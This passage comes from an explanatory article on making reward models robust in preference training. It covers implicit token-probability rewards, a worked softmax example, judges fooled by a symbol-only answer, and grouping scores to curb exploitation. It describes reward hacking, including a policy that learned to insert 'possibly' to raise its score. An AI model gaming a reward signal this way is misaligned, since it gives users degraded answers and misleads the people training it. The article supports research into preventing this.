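The second term rewards the network for retaining its ability to predict good text. Yang and colleagues reported better accuracy on unfamiliar data and less overoptimisation. RM-Distiller includes a similar term but uses the teacher's responses. It can also match the teacher's probabilities for each token if the two models share a vocabulary.

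This should help most when a small dataset would otherwise overwrite useful knowledge. It can't add knowledge the base model never had, which limits its value for a very small network. In the two-feature example, the term could preserve the feature for sense, but that feature's weight in the score would stay at its initial value.

### Scores from token probabilities

Developers can do without a scoring layer and use a language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward:

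r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the model before preference training. As described earlier, Razin and colleagues found that such scores failed on paraphrases that models with a scoring layer ranked correctly every time. Their explanation is that implicit scores depend more on the particular tokens in a response than on its meaning. They also reject a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model must be able to write a good answer before it can recognise one.

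A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model's possible one-word replies are "Yes" (probability 0.5), "No" (0.3), "Sure" (0.1) and "Nope" (0.1), and training changes only the last layer. A small step that prefers "Yes" to "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by δ and lowers that of "No" by δ. The other two logits don't move. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the log probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by

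0.5δ − 0.3δ = 0.2δ.

The model has learned nothing about which of those two is better. A scoring layer computes the score from a representation of the whole response, so if the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes", training that raises the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". It can also raise the score of nonsense that the network represents like a good answer.

Replacing scores with a judge model that writes out a verdict does not remove the problem either. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that such judges can accept an answer that contains only a symbol.

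### Ignoring small differences in score

Even a reward model that separates good answers from bad ones can give equally good answers very different scores, and a policy can learn from those differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

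Their remedy leaves the reward model as it is and groups its scores before the policy trains on them. They score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and use the spread σ as a measure of uncertainty. For two responses whose scores differ by d, they estimate the probability that the true difference is smaller than a tolerance T:

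Φ((T − d)/s) − Φ((−T − d)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Responses join the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in it. The groups then receive whole numbers as rewards, in order of their average score.

The researchers tested grouped scores on a reward model they had trained partly to favour hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and later inserted "possibly" where it made no grammatical sense. With grouped scores, the policy hedged less and converged on a readable answer.

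They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four public reward models, with two strengths of KL penalty. Across three benchmarks, grouping gave a clear improvement in 10 of 24 comparisons and no clear difference in the other 14. Each result comes from three runs, and a few runs failed completely. With the weaker penalty, grouping raised the average score on the MATH benchmark from 19.1 to 38.0 for one reward model, and from 39.5 to 45.9 for GRM, the reward model of Yang and colleagues. Even with grouping, both scores were below the original policy's 47.2, so training still made the policy worse. The GRM result also shows that hidden-state regularisation alone does not prevent a decline. Grouping made training take about 15% longer.

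The method targets small, misleading differences in score. Its theory assumes that errors never exceed half the gap between two levels of quality, which excludes cases where nonsense outscores a good answer. Greater uncertainty can also make the formula less likely to group two scores, which is the opposite of what is needed here. With a tolerance of 10 and a required probability of 0.8, two scores that differ by 8 share a group if σ is 1 for both (probability 0.92) but not if σ is 3 for both (0.68). A strange response with an uncertain score is therefore more likely to keep its lead.

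Comparing responses within a group would do little to offset a very high score for nonsense. The policy in these experiments learned from groups of eight responses, with each reward measured against the group's average and spread. If seven ordinary responses receive 0 and a nonsense response receives 1, the nonsense is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. This is the furthest above the average that any one of eight responses can be, however high its raw score.

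### What is known about small reward models

Few of these methods have results below a billion parameters. The table lists the smallest reward model for which the studies above give a result:

| Change | Smallest reward model | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 7 million | Beats a single model 61% of the time in best-of-n, 59% with PPO |
| Three scoring layers on one network | 1.3 billion | Similar to three separate networks |
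| RRM | 2 billion | RewardBench accuracy 65.5% to 67.0% |
| CROME | 2 billion | RewardBench accuracy 65.5% to 72.5% |
| RM-Distiller | 3 billion | RewardBench accuracy 71.8% to 80.2% |
| REFORM | 7 billion | Usually smaller losses on altered responses |
| Grouped scores | 8 billion | Less exploitation of hedging |

Researchers have compared RRM with both CROME and REFORM on the same data and base models, but only the comparison with CROME includes a model as small as 2 billion parameters. Ensembles are the only method with evidence from reward models both smaller and larger than Branwen's network, which has 124 million parameters. They are also practical at that scale, since five models with 44 million parameters each total 220 million, about a sixth as many as the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

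None of the results in the table comes from a test that compared gibberish with sound answers. Adding such pairs to the training data is the obvious next step, and Bukharin and colleagues showed, through adversarial retraining, that this can work in a model with 8 billion parameters. It may not be enough for much smaller networks. In Branwen's project, new loops still scored well after training on thousands of comparisons that loops had lost.
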